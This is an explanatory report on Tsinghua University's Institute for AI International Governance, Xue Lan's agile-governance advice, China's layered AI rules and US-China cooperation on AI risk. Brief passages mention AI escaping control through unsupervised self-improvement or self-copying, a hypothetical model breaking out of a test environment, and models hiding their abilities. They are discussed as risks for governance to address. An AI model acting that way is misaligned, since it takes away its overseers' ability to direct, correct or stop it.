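# The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University

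## What the institute is and how it is connected to Chinese policymaking

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a policy research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its scholars study how states, companies and international organisations should govern artificial intelligence, and they advise policymakers in China and abroad. Tsinghua approved the institute in April 2020, and Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy, leads it as dean. According to I-AIIG's *Overview*, it is a "university-level" institution, meaning it belongs to the university as a whole rather than to one of its schools. Its stated purposes are to raise Tsinghua's influence in the field and to provide "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in global AI governance.

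I-AIIG's *Research Focus* lists three areas: the ethics and governance of AI, its international governance, and its use in industry, with self-driving cars as the main case. The institute does not make rules, or build or test AI systems. The first area includes extreme risks from "potentially uncontrollable AI systems", a concern mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer direct, correct or stop it. In a *People's Daily* interview translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), Xue described one way this could happen: AI repeatedly improves itself with no engineer involved, and nobody can know how capable it will become.

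The term "AI safety" is ambiguous in translated Chinese texts because Mandarin has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, follow the analyst Matt Sheehan in warning that when Communist Party documents call for "safe" and "controllable" AI, the phrase has historically meant national security and the state's sovereign control over the technology. That is a different concern from whether a system might escape its operators, so readers have to check which one the writer meant.

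An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body tasked with studying and reducing risks from AI, often by testing models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Elmgren and Guest give these early institutes three functions: technical research, including tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or tends to use them; standard-setting; and cooperation at home and abroad. In 2024, when China had no official AISI, they searched for Chinese bodies doing similar work. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a summary from IAPS, the think tank that published their report, recommends that foreign governments turn to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the industry ministry, for model evaluations, and to a committee of the national standards body for standards. It recommends I-AIIG only for international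 cooperation. That still seems right, although I-AIIG has since helped to set up China's official counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

Part of this cooperation is "track two" dialogue. In ordinary ("track one") diplomacy, officials negotiate for their governments. In track two, experts from different countries meet unofficially, sometimes with their governments' knowledge, and try out ideas that officials could not yet put forward. The participants cannot commit their governments to anything, even in a joint statement, which makes it easier for them to talk frankly.

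### Leadership, staff, partners and money

I-AIIG has one dean and two vice deans. One vice dean, Liang Zheng, often speaks for the institute in public. The other, Xiao Qian, is also deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. That center is led by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and has held a long series of track two talks on AI and national security with American think tanks.

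Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, chairs the academic committee. I-AIIG's *Academic Members* also lists several other senior Chinese scientists, including Zhang Bo, Gao Wen and Zhang Ya-Qin, and one prominent foreigner, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned for years about the loss of control over AI. The committee gives the policy institute access to technical knowledge, but how much it steers the research is unclear, and famous members of a university committee may do little routine work. The institute also has research fellows, postdoctoral fellows and doctoral students below the leadership, and I-AIIG's *Administration* lists four staff. The organisation is small for the number of events it runs.

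Many of those events depend on partners. I-AIIG's *International Cooperation Network* lists United Nations agencies first, including UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and the International Telecommunication Union. It then lists universities in Melbourne, Munich, Singapore and Hong Kong, and three Southeast Asian government bodies: Singapore's media and communications regulator, Malaysia's science ministry and Indonesia's research agency. The older *Overview* also named Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon, which the newer list omits. Both lists are open-ended, so those ties may still exist, but the institute now emphasizes the UN and Asian governments.

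The institute's ties with the UN have grown closest. In November 2025 I-AIIG accepted a UNESCO prize for research on AI ethics (I-AIIG, 2025). In April 2026 the United Nations University opened a centre for responsible AI development, hosted by I-AIIG (*United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub*, 2026). In July 2026 I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance ran an official side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. These links give the institute an audience outside China that does not depend on relations between Beijing and Washington.

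Much less information is available about the institute's funding. I-AIIG's Chinese-language website has separate headings for government projects, company projects and self-initiated research, and another for a "strategic cooperation and development committee". Presumably both public bodies and firms pay for some of the work, but the headings give no amounts. The proportions would matter because a company that commissions research on AI regulation may also be subject to that regulation. Xue also seems to have a business tie. The Org's *Xue Lan*, a profile in a commercial directory, lists him as an independent non-executive director of the computer maker Lenovo. This is relevant when he argues for light penalties on companies, though it is not evidence that Lenovo has shaped his views.

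### Xue Lan's career and present posts

Xue studied government before he turned to AI. He took a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua, according to Schwarzman College's *薛澜*. From 2000 to 2018 he held a series of deanships at Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, and by the end he was its head. His research covers science and technology policy, crisis management and global governance, which helps explain why his writing on AI focuses on institutional questions, such as who learns of a danger, how fast a rule can change and what makes a company cooperate.

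He is now dean of both I-AIIG and Schwarzman College, whose master's programme draws about 80 per cent of its students from outside China. He also holds an adjunct chair at Carnegie Mellon and a non-resident fellowship at the Brookings Institution. Few people with his standing in Beijing have had such long ties to American universities and think tanks.

Xue's public offices are harder to establish because his biographies differ. The most important is chair of the national expert committee on AI governance, which the Ministry of Science and Technology backs, and he most likely still holds that post. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote that he "was the chair" of a ministry advisory body, as if the appointment had ended, but the sentence is about a document from 2021 and may mean only that he was chair at the time.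 Fudan University's later profile, *Xue Lan* (2026), dated 16 July, calls him the committee's director in the present tense. So, in substance, does the introduction to *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), an English version of a speech that Xue checked. These two sources are not fully independent, because institutions copy biographies from one another.

Xue Lan's position as counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, is a little less certain. Schwarzman College and the World Economic Forum's *Xue Lan* both list it, but the two profiles from the summer of 2026 do not. Short biographies often omit posts, though, and neither profile suggests that he has stepped down. Both list him as a current member of the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration and of an advisory board on science and innovation at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. He also sat on the first Leadership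 Panel of the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

### How a scholar reaches Chinese policymakers

Singer and colleagues explain that academics are among the main carriers of policy ideas in China. They bring technical knowledge and news of foreign practice to officials, and some advise senior leaders directly. The Party also influences academics. University presidents are generally Party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national objectives. Elmgren and Guest quote researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who say more bluntly that the Party has "extensive control over university administration, staffing, and research priorities." An institute in this position can be close to government and still do serious research, but it is much less likely to publish a direct attack on a policy the leadership has settled.

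Expert committees are the most formal channel. A ministry appoints scholars and company scientists, asks them for guidance or a draft, and then decides what to do with the result. The national expert committee has written ethical principles for AI in this way. But committee members may rarely be consulted. Xue also joined an AI Strategic Advisory Committee that first met in November 2017. One member told a newspaper that its job was to give the government professional, strategic guidance. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* found press reports of only one later event that the whole committee had attended, in February 2019. The committee may have met or sent advice in private, but given the public evidence, Xue's membership alone is weak evidence of how often anyone asked for his opinion.

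Other channels are less formal. In March 2026 Xue spoke on AI governance at the China Development Forum, which the State Council's own research centre organises. He was on a panel with Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology, according to the China Development Research Foundation's record of the session, *人工智能治理* (2026) ("AI governance"). Li and Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, have also been guests at an I-AIIG event. Retired officials of this rank have contacts in government, and an institute that sees them regularly has informal access to ministries.

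Scholars also give advice in published articles, which outsiders can read. In an October 2026 article for a Shandong broadcaster, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("The state of global AI governance and its opportunities"), Xue (2026) praises the four proposals on AI governance that President Xi Jinping had made in July. He then suggests that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had just launched, should start with an arrangement for countries to accept each other's safety tests. He also names a system for reporting risks from frontier models as a likely first topic for talks with Washington. Accepting the official direction and filling in the detail is probably the safest way for a Chinese academic to propose something new.

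Praise of official policy therefore carries little information. When Liang commended China's Global Governance Initiative on state television, in CGTN's *Expert* (2025), his praise did not show whether I-AIIG had helped to shape it or had any reservations. Agreement between the institute and the government does not prove influence either, since officials may choose advisers who already think as they do. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, suggest only that the scholars around CnAISDA "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking about AI risk.

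### Advising, representing and deciding

People outside China easily confuse advising, representing and deciding when they meet a Tsinghua dean with several government titles. An adviser gives information or recommendations that someone else is free to ignore. A representative has a mandate to speak on another's behalf. A decision-maker has the authority to make a rule or to make commitments for a state.

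Nearly all of Xue's public posts are advisory. A counsellor advises the cabinet, the chair of an expert committee advises a ministry, and members of the UN public administration committee give their views as individuals rather than as delegates of their countries. The Party leadership, the State Council and the ministries and agencies under it make the decisions about AI in China. For example, Elmgren and Guest write that a company must pass a review by the Cyberspace Administration of China before it can offer a generative AI product to the public. I-AIIG has no part in that approval. Xue can propose a first topic for talks between Beijing and Washington, but the two presidents made the decision to hold those talks, in May 2026.

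An appearance in Washington shows how the roles can be confused. On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public panel on Capitol Hill about existential risks from AI and asked Xue what China was doing to regulate them. The institute published the transcript as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). In it, Xue introduced himself as a lifelong student of science and technology policy. He explained the Chinese approach, largely with approval, and added that it "still has weaknesses and problems". He was giving a scholar's account of Chinese policy and had no authority to offer the senator anything on China's behalf, though an American listener could reasonably have taken his account for the Chinese position.

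Xue comes closest to representing China through CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues judge that the association's main function is to speak for the country in international discussions of AI. Fu Ying has written that it was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues could not determine which part of the government gave that support, or how far the government lets the association's scholars speak in China's name.

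## Its research and its advice on regulating AI in China

Much of what I-AIIG's scholars write about Chinese regulation starts from the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. The problem is old, but Xue thinks AI makes it unusually severe. He gave two reasons in an interview with the podcaster Kaiser Kuo, *Agile Governance* (2026). New frontier models used to come out about every six months and now sometimes come out within weeks, and AI affects almost every part of economic and daily life, whereas biotechnology affects only certain sectors. The technology changes before a regulator can gather evidence, consult those involved and draft careful rules.

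People also take up AI very quickly. Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng (the institute's vice dean) and Zhang Hui point out in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* (2024) ("Improving the soft-law governance of AI") that ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months, so harm can spread widely before any rule exists. A further difficulty, Xue said in remarks translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), is that companies may not know what worries regulators, and regulators may not know what risks a new technology brings.

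### Agile and adaptive governance

Xue's answer is agile governance, which he defined on Senator Sanders's panel in April 2026. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he wants regulators to act quickly, accept that a rule will have "some holes here and there", and update it later. He also wants them to stop playing "cat and mouse" with companies and work with them to identify risks. He says regulators should avoid heavy punishment where it may not work, except when the public interest is in clear danger.

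These features support one another. A regulator who acts early knows little and needs information from the companies, but a company is unlikely to report a fault in its own model if it expects a ruinous fine. Xue did not state this last point explicitly on the panel, but it is probably the best argument for light penalties. In 2024 he recommended that AI companies learn from self-regulation in civil aviation and nuclear power. Both industries depend on operators reporting their own mistakes, but they also have strict regulators who can ground an aircraft or close a plant.

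Under adaptive governance, a government adds regulation in layers and learns from each, rather than trying to pass one comprehensive law. In Xue's account, China combines this gradual layering with quick, lightly enforced rules. A government could do one without the other, for example by amending a comprehensive law every year, or by adding narrow rules slowly and enforcing them harshly.

In *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Hua traces the term "agile governance" to a World Economic Forum white paper of January 2018. Xue and his co-authors have tried to make the idea usable for Chinese officials, who would get very little guidance from the principle alone. Xue, Jia and Zhao (2024) argue that regulators who work through a bureaucratic hierarchy are badly placed to handle uncertainty, and therefore sort AI risks into classes according to the features of each industry and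 match each class with a set of policy tools.

At the China Development Forum in March 2026, Xue applied the idea to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to the China Development Research Foundation's record, he cited an evaluation of 3,984 "skills", or add-ons, for the agent OpenClaw, in which researchers found security problems in 36.8 per cent. He concluded that regulators should now consider what a system does as well as what it writes. He also said developers should isolate an agent's permissions and monitor it throughout, so that people can verify its actions, intervene in them and trace them afterwards.

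### How China built its rules in layers

China began with eight ethical principles for AI, which the national expert committee issued in June 2019. They include fairness, privacy and controllability. The eighth, agile governance, includes a call to "anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", according to DigiChina's full translation, *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019). In September 2021 the committee added ethical norms, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. One basic requirement is that people must be able to shut down an AI system at any time. The introduction to CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), points out that the norms include no enforcement method or punishments.

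China's binding rules on AI come from the state. Its laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information apply to AI companies because they run networks and handle data. Regulators then wrote narrower rules for particular technologies. Rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see online, came in late 2021, rules on synthetic media such as deepfakes took effect in January 2023, and rules on generative AI followed in July 2023. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach and notes that China still has no unified AI law.

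China's layered rules are still changing. In April 2026 China released trial rules on ethics review, which the 2021 norms had left voluntary. According to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*, an earlier draft required follow-up reviews of approved projects, generally at least once a year, and emergency reviews within 72 hours. China may also pass a general AI law. *中国人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI legislation in China"), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, reports that China has committed to more research on AI legislation and will move forward with drafting. If a comprehensive law follows, layering will have been a stage in Chinese regulation rather than an alternative to such a law.

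The rules on generative AI are the best example of the method. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and took comments for a month. It issued the final text on 10 July with six other agencies, including the science ministry and the national planning commission. The title still included the word "interim", according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Sun and Zeng compare the two versions in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* and show that the final rules were considerably softer than the draft.

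| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must "take effective measures to improve" its quality |
| Illegal output | Providers have three months to prevent the model from generating it again | Providers must stop it, remove it and report it |
| Penalties for refusal to cooperate or serious violations | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and suspension or termination of the service | Suspension of the service |
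| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Systems that an organisation does not offer to the public | Unclear | Outside the rules |

The final text also dropped a duty to verify users' real identities, according to Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Other provisions became stricter. The rules now covered foreign services available to the Chinese public, and inspectors could demand training data and algorithms where the draft had required only descriptions. Services able to influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. By early September, eleven companies reportedly had approval to offer their services to the public.

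Sun and Zeng think that several of the changes came from comments by companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, and research institutes linked to the authorities. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) attributes the loosening to China's wish to compete for leadership in AI. Working with companies can both improve and weaken rules. No company could have guaranteed the accuracy of everything its model learned from the internet, so the new wording on training data corrected a mistake. The ban on profiling was workable and protected users, and its removal mainly helped companies.

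### Measurable governance

In November 2025 the institute examined whether AI governance, in China and elsewhere, has much effect. *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the gap between AI development and governance is widening. AI is moving into industry and the physical world through agents and robots, while governance shows "superficial prosperity", with many summits and declarations, most of which are not binding.

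The institute attributes the gap to four contradictions:

- AI's abilities and risks keep changing, while regulation needs stable knowledge.
- Policymakers often treat development and governance as opposites, and so put governance off.
- Countries that compete over AI loosen their own rules and promote international standards that suit them.
- Regulators have poor tools for complex risks, and they lack a common "yardstick" for turning agreed principles into measurable standards.

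It then makes four recommendations. Governments should try adaptive frameworks, by which it means regulatory sandboxes (controlled real-world trials of new products) and standards written while a technology is still in development. Rival countries should hold regular talks on matters such as safety, where their interests overlap. Scientists and industry bodies should do more to set standards and safety limits, and companies should turn their voluntary safety frameworks into something outsiders can audit. The last recommendation is measurable governance, a "systematic, quantifiable framework" for evaluating how AI is governed.

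The framework would mainly measure countries. An index would show, for instance, whether a country combined "strong technology" with "weak regulation", or the reverse. The institute does not specify indicators, say who would do the scoring, or propose penalties for a low score. It expects published results to steer governments and investors towards neglected work, such as safety technology, and common criteria to make national rules more compatible.

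An index of countries cannot show whether a company tested a particular model before releasing it. Laws, strategies and agencies are also the easiest things to count, so a careless index would reward the superficiality that the institute complains about. If Tsinghua scholars scored both China and the United States, readers abroad would doubt the result unless they could check the data. The brief recommendation on auditable company frameworks seems more promising, because an auditor can compare a company's promises with its test records.

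### Roads and traffic law for AI

In a July 2026 speech about how societies absorb technology, Xue argued more broadly for better institutions. He compared today's large language models to early car engines. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, Xue said, cars were novelties for the rich, and most people still relied on horses. Cars became useful to everyone else only between about 1910 and 1945, when cheap models arrived together with better roads, petrol stations, insurance, driving licences and traffic law. After the Second World War, they reshaped cities and, through the demand for oil, world politics.

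In Xue's view, AI still lacks its equivalent of roads and traffic law. It needs physical infrastructure, such as data centres and electricity, and institutions that settle who owns data, who is liable when a system fails, and who audits and certifies it. Organisations also have to redesign their work around AI, and the public has to trust it. Xue gave two examples of technology that had advanced before these conditions were in place. Some systems reportedly read medical images better than doctors do, but it is unclear who is responsible when a life is at stake. Officials in California had told him a few years earlier that self-driving lorries were technically ready for long motorway routes, but that drivers' unions strongly opposed them.

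On this account, governance helps a technology spread as well as restraining it, which is a useful reply to people who think every rule slows technology down. The analogy is weaker as a guide to timing, because traffic law developed over decades, largely in response to accidents that each hurt a limited number of people. In his *People's Daily* interview, translated by Pekingnology, Xue himself said that societies once had decades or even a century to adapt to a new technology, whereas one can now arrive "like a tsunami".

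Xue also counts the Chinese public's positive attitude to AI as an advantage. One of the institute's empirical papers, *The decision-making by citizens* (2024), suggests that this good will has limits. It examines what happens when a government office uses AI to answer people's requests, questions or complaints. Almost all of China's provincial and prefecture-level governments already have chatbots on their websites. The researchers distinguished rule-driven systems, which follow instructions people wrote in advance, from learning-driven systems such as large language models, which find patterns in data.

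The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which participants respond to imagined situations whose features vary. They varied who or what would reply, the channel, the purpose of the contact, and how complex and urgent the matter was, to estimate each feature's effect separately. The 763 participants gave six observations each, for a total of 4,578. People were much less likely to make contact if AI would answer than if a human would, and less likely still if the AI was learning-driven rather than rule-driven. Changing the other features did little to reduce this reluctance. Young, highly educated people were the least willing to contact an AI responder, the reverse of the usual digital divide.

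The researchers recommend using AI to assist human staff, not to replace them. Their participants responded to hypothetical cases, and someone with an urgent problem might behave differently. The result still matters for agile governance, because a government that plans to correct its rules as it goes needs to hear complaints, and a chatbot that discourages people from complaining would deprive it of that information.

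### Alibaba's part in the institute's advice

I-AIIG has also written policy advice with Alibaba, one of China's largest technology firms and a company that the rules affect. In 2024 they released a draft for comment, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and the Chinese approach"). Two Alibaba employees, Gu Dengchen and Liu Ming, wrote it with two members of the institute, and both of I-AIIG's vice deans reviewed it.

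The four authors' central idea is that governance should serve development. They accept that loss of control and misuse are the main international concerns about frontier AI, and they call for a scientific panel modelled on the UN's climate panel. But they ask governments to be patient. They argue that nobody yet understands the technology or its risks well, so regulators may stifle the industry by treating a possible danger as if it had already arrived. They conclude that failing to develop is itself the greatest risk.

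Alibaba had an obvious interest in that conclusion because it develops AI models, sells access to them and uses them in its own business. The paper devotes a box to the company's achievements, including a claim that its latest closed model had overtaken GPT-4 Turbo in Chinese, and elsewhere praises cloud providers, including Alibaba's, for driving down prices. The paper discloses its authors' employers at the end, and its warning about premature rules may be right, but it should not count as independent support for light regulation. Xue's emphasis was different in his *People's Daily* interview two years later, when he said that society could not simply let the developers of large models push it along.

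### Light penalties and unpredictable rules

A developer that spends two more months testing a model may let a rival release first. If the penalty for skipping the tests is mild, the delay may hurt the developer more than the punishment would. The largest fine in the 2023 draft, 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), would hardly have influenced a company like Baidu, so its removal probably made little difference. Suspension is a more serious threat, since users can move to a competitor, and so is being refused the approval that many services need before launch. The final rules do not cover systems that a company keeps to itself, so they would not apply to an AI improving itself inside a laboratory, which is one of the dangers Xue fears most.

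Liang, the institute's vice dean, and his co-authors Zeng and Zhang reviewed China's "soft law" on AI, meaning principles, standards and pledges that the state does not enforce. They found that most of it had no penalties or supervision, and that nobody could verify its effects. An internet industry association had issued dozens of pledges and appeals, but companies had rarely told it that these were useful in practice. Tencent, Alibaba and the facial-recognition company Megvii had all set up ethics committees, but the three researchers found no published cases or transparency reports from any of them. They still see a large role for soft law, but they want binding law behind it, along with audits, certification, and lighter penalties for companies that comply.

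Xue answers the worry about weak deterrence with an exception for clear danger to the public interest. This works for visible harms such as fraud, but less well for loss of control, where the danger might become clear only when it was too late to act. Xue's own views on loss of control go beyond agile governance. He told *People's Daily* that advance preparation is essential and that the world must avoid uncontrolled self-improvement by AI. A rule that prevented this would have to be strict from the start.

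Light formal penalties may also work better in China than elsewhere, because officials have other ways to influence companies. Cheng (2025) found that local governments use financial support to align AI firms with the central government's aims. A country without such influence could adopt the same penalties and get much less cooperation from companies.

Flexible rules also make it harder for companies to plan. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, warned in its stock-market filing that it had no assurance that regulators would always find it compliant, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). This is modest evidence, because such filings routinely list even unlikely risks, but companies do face uncertainty when a regulator can rewrite a rule within months. Xue acknowledged the problem in 2024, when he said that worries about unstable capital-market policy were one reason for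 short-term investment in Chinese AI and called for governance that was "predictable" as well as agile. He has not explained in detail how to achieve both. One way would be to give advance notice of changes and set fixed dates for review.

He also concedes that the approach has not solved the pacing problem. On the Sanders panel, he admitted that the Chinese system has weaknesses and said that governance must always play "the catch-up game". In the *People's Daily* interview, he praised China for legislating quickly when problems appear, but added that lawmaking must be careful and deliberate, so it tends to lag behind technology.

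### Influence on Chinese rules

The clearest evidence of Xue's influence is in China's non-binding guidance on AI. Technology Times reported that he headed the committee that wrote the 2019 principles and presented them to the public. Agile governance was one of the principles, so a committee he led put the phrase into an official document. This was not I-AIIG's work, because Tsinghua approved the institute only in 2020.

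The evidence of influence on the binding rules is much weaker. The "tolerant and cautious" management promised in the final text on generative AI sounds like Xue, and the text's mild penalties match his advice. But no public record shows that he or the institute drafted or changed a particular clause, though any private advice may have gone unrecorded. Sun and Zeng do not name I-AIIG among those whose comments seem to have mattered.

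Many other people in China hold similar views. A former vice-minister of industry called for agile governance in China Daily in March 2026. In *Progressive AI regulation*, the legal scholar Zhang (2026) describes rapid, targeted rules as the distinctive feature of the Chinese approach. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends "moving fast in small steps". In *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, Zhu (2026) counts six main groups involved in the country's AI governance. Because so many people give similar advice, a rule that agrees with Xue's views could have come from any of them.

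## Its case for international cooperation on AI risk

Xue sorts the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control, and systemic effects on different parts of society. Loss of control worries him most. In his July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, which Pekingnology translated, he said that misuse and loss of control had "already begun to emerge", while systemic effects were only starting because society had not yet adopted AI on a large scale. A government can handle many systemic effects, such as those on jobs and schools, through its own policies, but it has much less protection against a system that escapes control abroad or a foreign model that helps someone build a weapon.

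In May 2024 Xue co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", an article in the journal *Science*, with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and several members of the institute's academic committee, including Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and wanted governments to be ready to halt the development of systems with worrying abilities. Xue has also signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. In the Beijing statement of March 2024, the signatories proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

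A statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025 goes further. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. According to Pekingnology's transcript of Senator Sanders's panel, Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, said there that Xue had joined the statement. Xue did not dispute this in his own remarks, so he very probably signed.

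He was more guarded in July. He said that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to "hit the pause button". When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he did not answer directly and instead talked about the danger of self-improving AI. He added that people often speak of a partnership between humans and AI, but he thought humanity must keep ultimate control.

According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi Jinping, too, told President Trump in November that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. A ban on superintelligence would go well beyond that, and there is no sign that Beijing supports one.

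### Safety as a global public good

In September 2024 the scientists at an IDAIS meeting in Venice said that states should recognise AI safety as a global public good. Such a good benefits all countries, cannot easily be withheld from any of them, and is not depleted by use. The eradication of smallpox is a standard example. Xue put the idea more simply on the Sanders panel: "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe."

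The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A serious accident or attack involving frontier AI would harm people outside the country where it began.
2. Work that prevents such a disaster therefore protects every country, including those that paid nothing for it.
3. Whoever pays for the work bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Each country will therefore do too little, especially if it fears falling behind a rival.
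4. All countries would be better off if they agreed on a minimum of safety work and shared the cost.

The first step is convincing for engineered diseases and large cyberattacks but much less so for a chatbot that gives poor medical advice, so the argument covers only part of what people call AI safety. The third step depends on how leaders judge the danger. A government that expected an uncontrolled system to ruin its own country first would be careful even without an agreement, but one that saw a small chance of disaster and an enormous benefit might go ahead and expose everyone else to the risk too.

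A published safety method fits the definition well. If a single laboratory finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities and publishes the method, developers everywhere can use it. But they may still ignore a method that delays a product or makes it less useful.

If ten countries are careful with AI and an eleventh releases a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, the caution of the ten does little to protect them. Economists call this a "weakest link" problem, because the least careful participant sets the level of safety for all. Publishing more research would not solve it, because the careless country would have to accept limits and others would need some way to check that it kept to them.

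Few countries, though, could be the weakest link at the frontier today. Xue said in July that perhaps only China and the United States had the resources to develop the largest models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The two governments could therefore deal with most of the danger for now. That will change as powerful models become cheaper to build, or if developers publish the weights of dangerous ones. Weights are the numbers that make a model work, and nobody can recall them once others have copies.

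### The Capitol Hill panel and its critics

Xue made this case to an American audience on 29 April 2026. He and Zeng joined Sanders's panel online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Xue told Sanders that international efforts so far were fragmented and "not very effective". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, the pacing problem and the rivalry between major powers.

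He also rejected the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race. Many leading companies are American or Chinese today, he said, but a disruptive innovation could change that, as it has in other industries. He preferred to describe a global contest between companies to offer better models with less risk to society. In the version I-AIIG published, he suggested that the two countries jointly develop safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols, and help poorer countries gain access to AI.

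This is hard to accept as a description of the present. Both governments treat each other as rivals in AI, and Xue's own remark in July about who can build the largest models suggests a contest between two countries. He has a better practical reason to object to the word "race". A government that believes it is racing a single opponent will count each month of testing as a month lost, and so will its opponent.

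Before the event began, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, criticised Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, and wrote that the real threat to safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. The Washington Post ran an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

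The critics had a point about standards, because whoever writes a safety standard helps decide what counts as harm, and China's rules on generative AI cover political content as well as dangerous abilities. The panel was also lopsided. Tegmark said AI was less regulated in the United States than sandwiches, while Xue, who could not criticize his own government as freely, mostly approved of Chinese regulation. This may have given some listeners too favorable a view of China's rules.

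Xue did not ask for any say over American law. Each country could accept a shared emergency protocol and still regulate its companies as it liked. Bessent's alternative, an American standard, cannot protect Americans from a Chinese model unless Chinese developers follow it, and they are unlikely to do so without some agreement between the two governments.

### Whether countries can share safety without sharing capability

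A harder objection is that cooperation on safety may help a rival build better AI. Some safety research clearly has this effect. For example, researchers began training models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make AI do what people want, and companies then used the method to turn language models into popular products. Sharing tests can also spread dangerous knowledge, because a detailed test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may show readers how to get that help.

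The three kinds of joint work that Xue proposed to Sanders differ considerably in how much they risk sharing AI capabilities. An emergency protocol needs contact details, a list of incidents to report and a deadline, none of which explains how to build a model. Safety standards are also fairly harmless if they state what a test must establish but omit the test questions. Safety technology is the most difficult to share safely, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army. It is therefore sensible to begin with protocols and standards, while governments could consider technologies case by case.

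A warning about an AI incident also reveals information to rivals. If a laboratory reports that its model broke out of a test environment, a rival learns that the laboratory has a model capable of it. Some Americans see such disclosures as a reason to talk. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials argue that the talks offer Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably make the same calculation about the United States. Some leakage is unavoidable, so each government has to decide whether an early warning is worth what it reveals, and it probably is for an incident that could cross borders within hours.

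### Xue's plan for global governance

In his October 2026 essay, Xue turned to how countries might organise all this. He begins with four contradictions in global AI governance, which are different from those in the institute's November 2025 report:

- Governance bodies are numerous but weak. The UN has legitimacy but lacks the resources to carry things out, the AI summits bind nobody, and industry's self-regulation lacks public accountability.
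- The major powers are moving apart. Xue says the United States treats AI as a contest to win, and he criticises the European Union for postponing its rules on high-risk systems until the end of 2027.
- Computing power, data and talent are concentrated in a few countries and companies, and the leading models learn mostly from English and a few other languages.
- Governance lags behind the risks. Safety institutes have divided along political lines and test models in incompatible ways, so one country cannot easily check another's findings about the same model.

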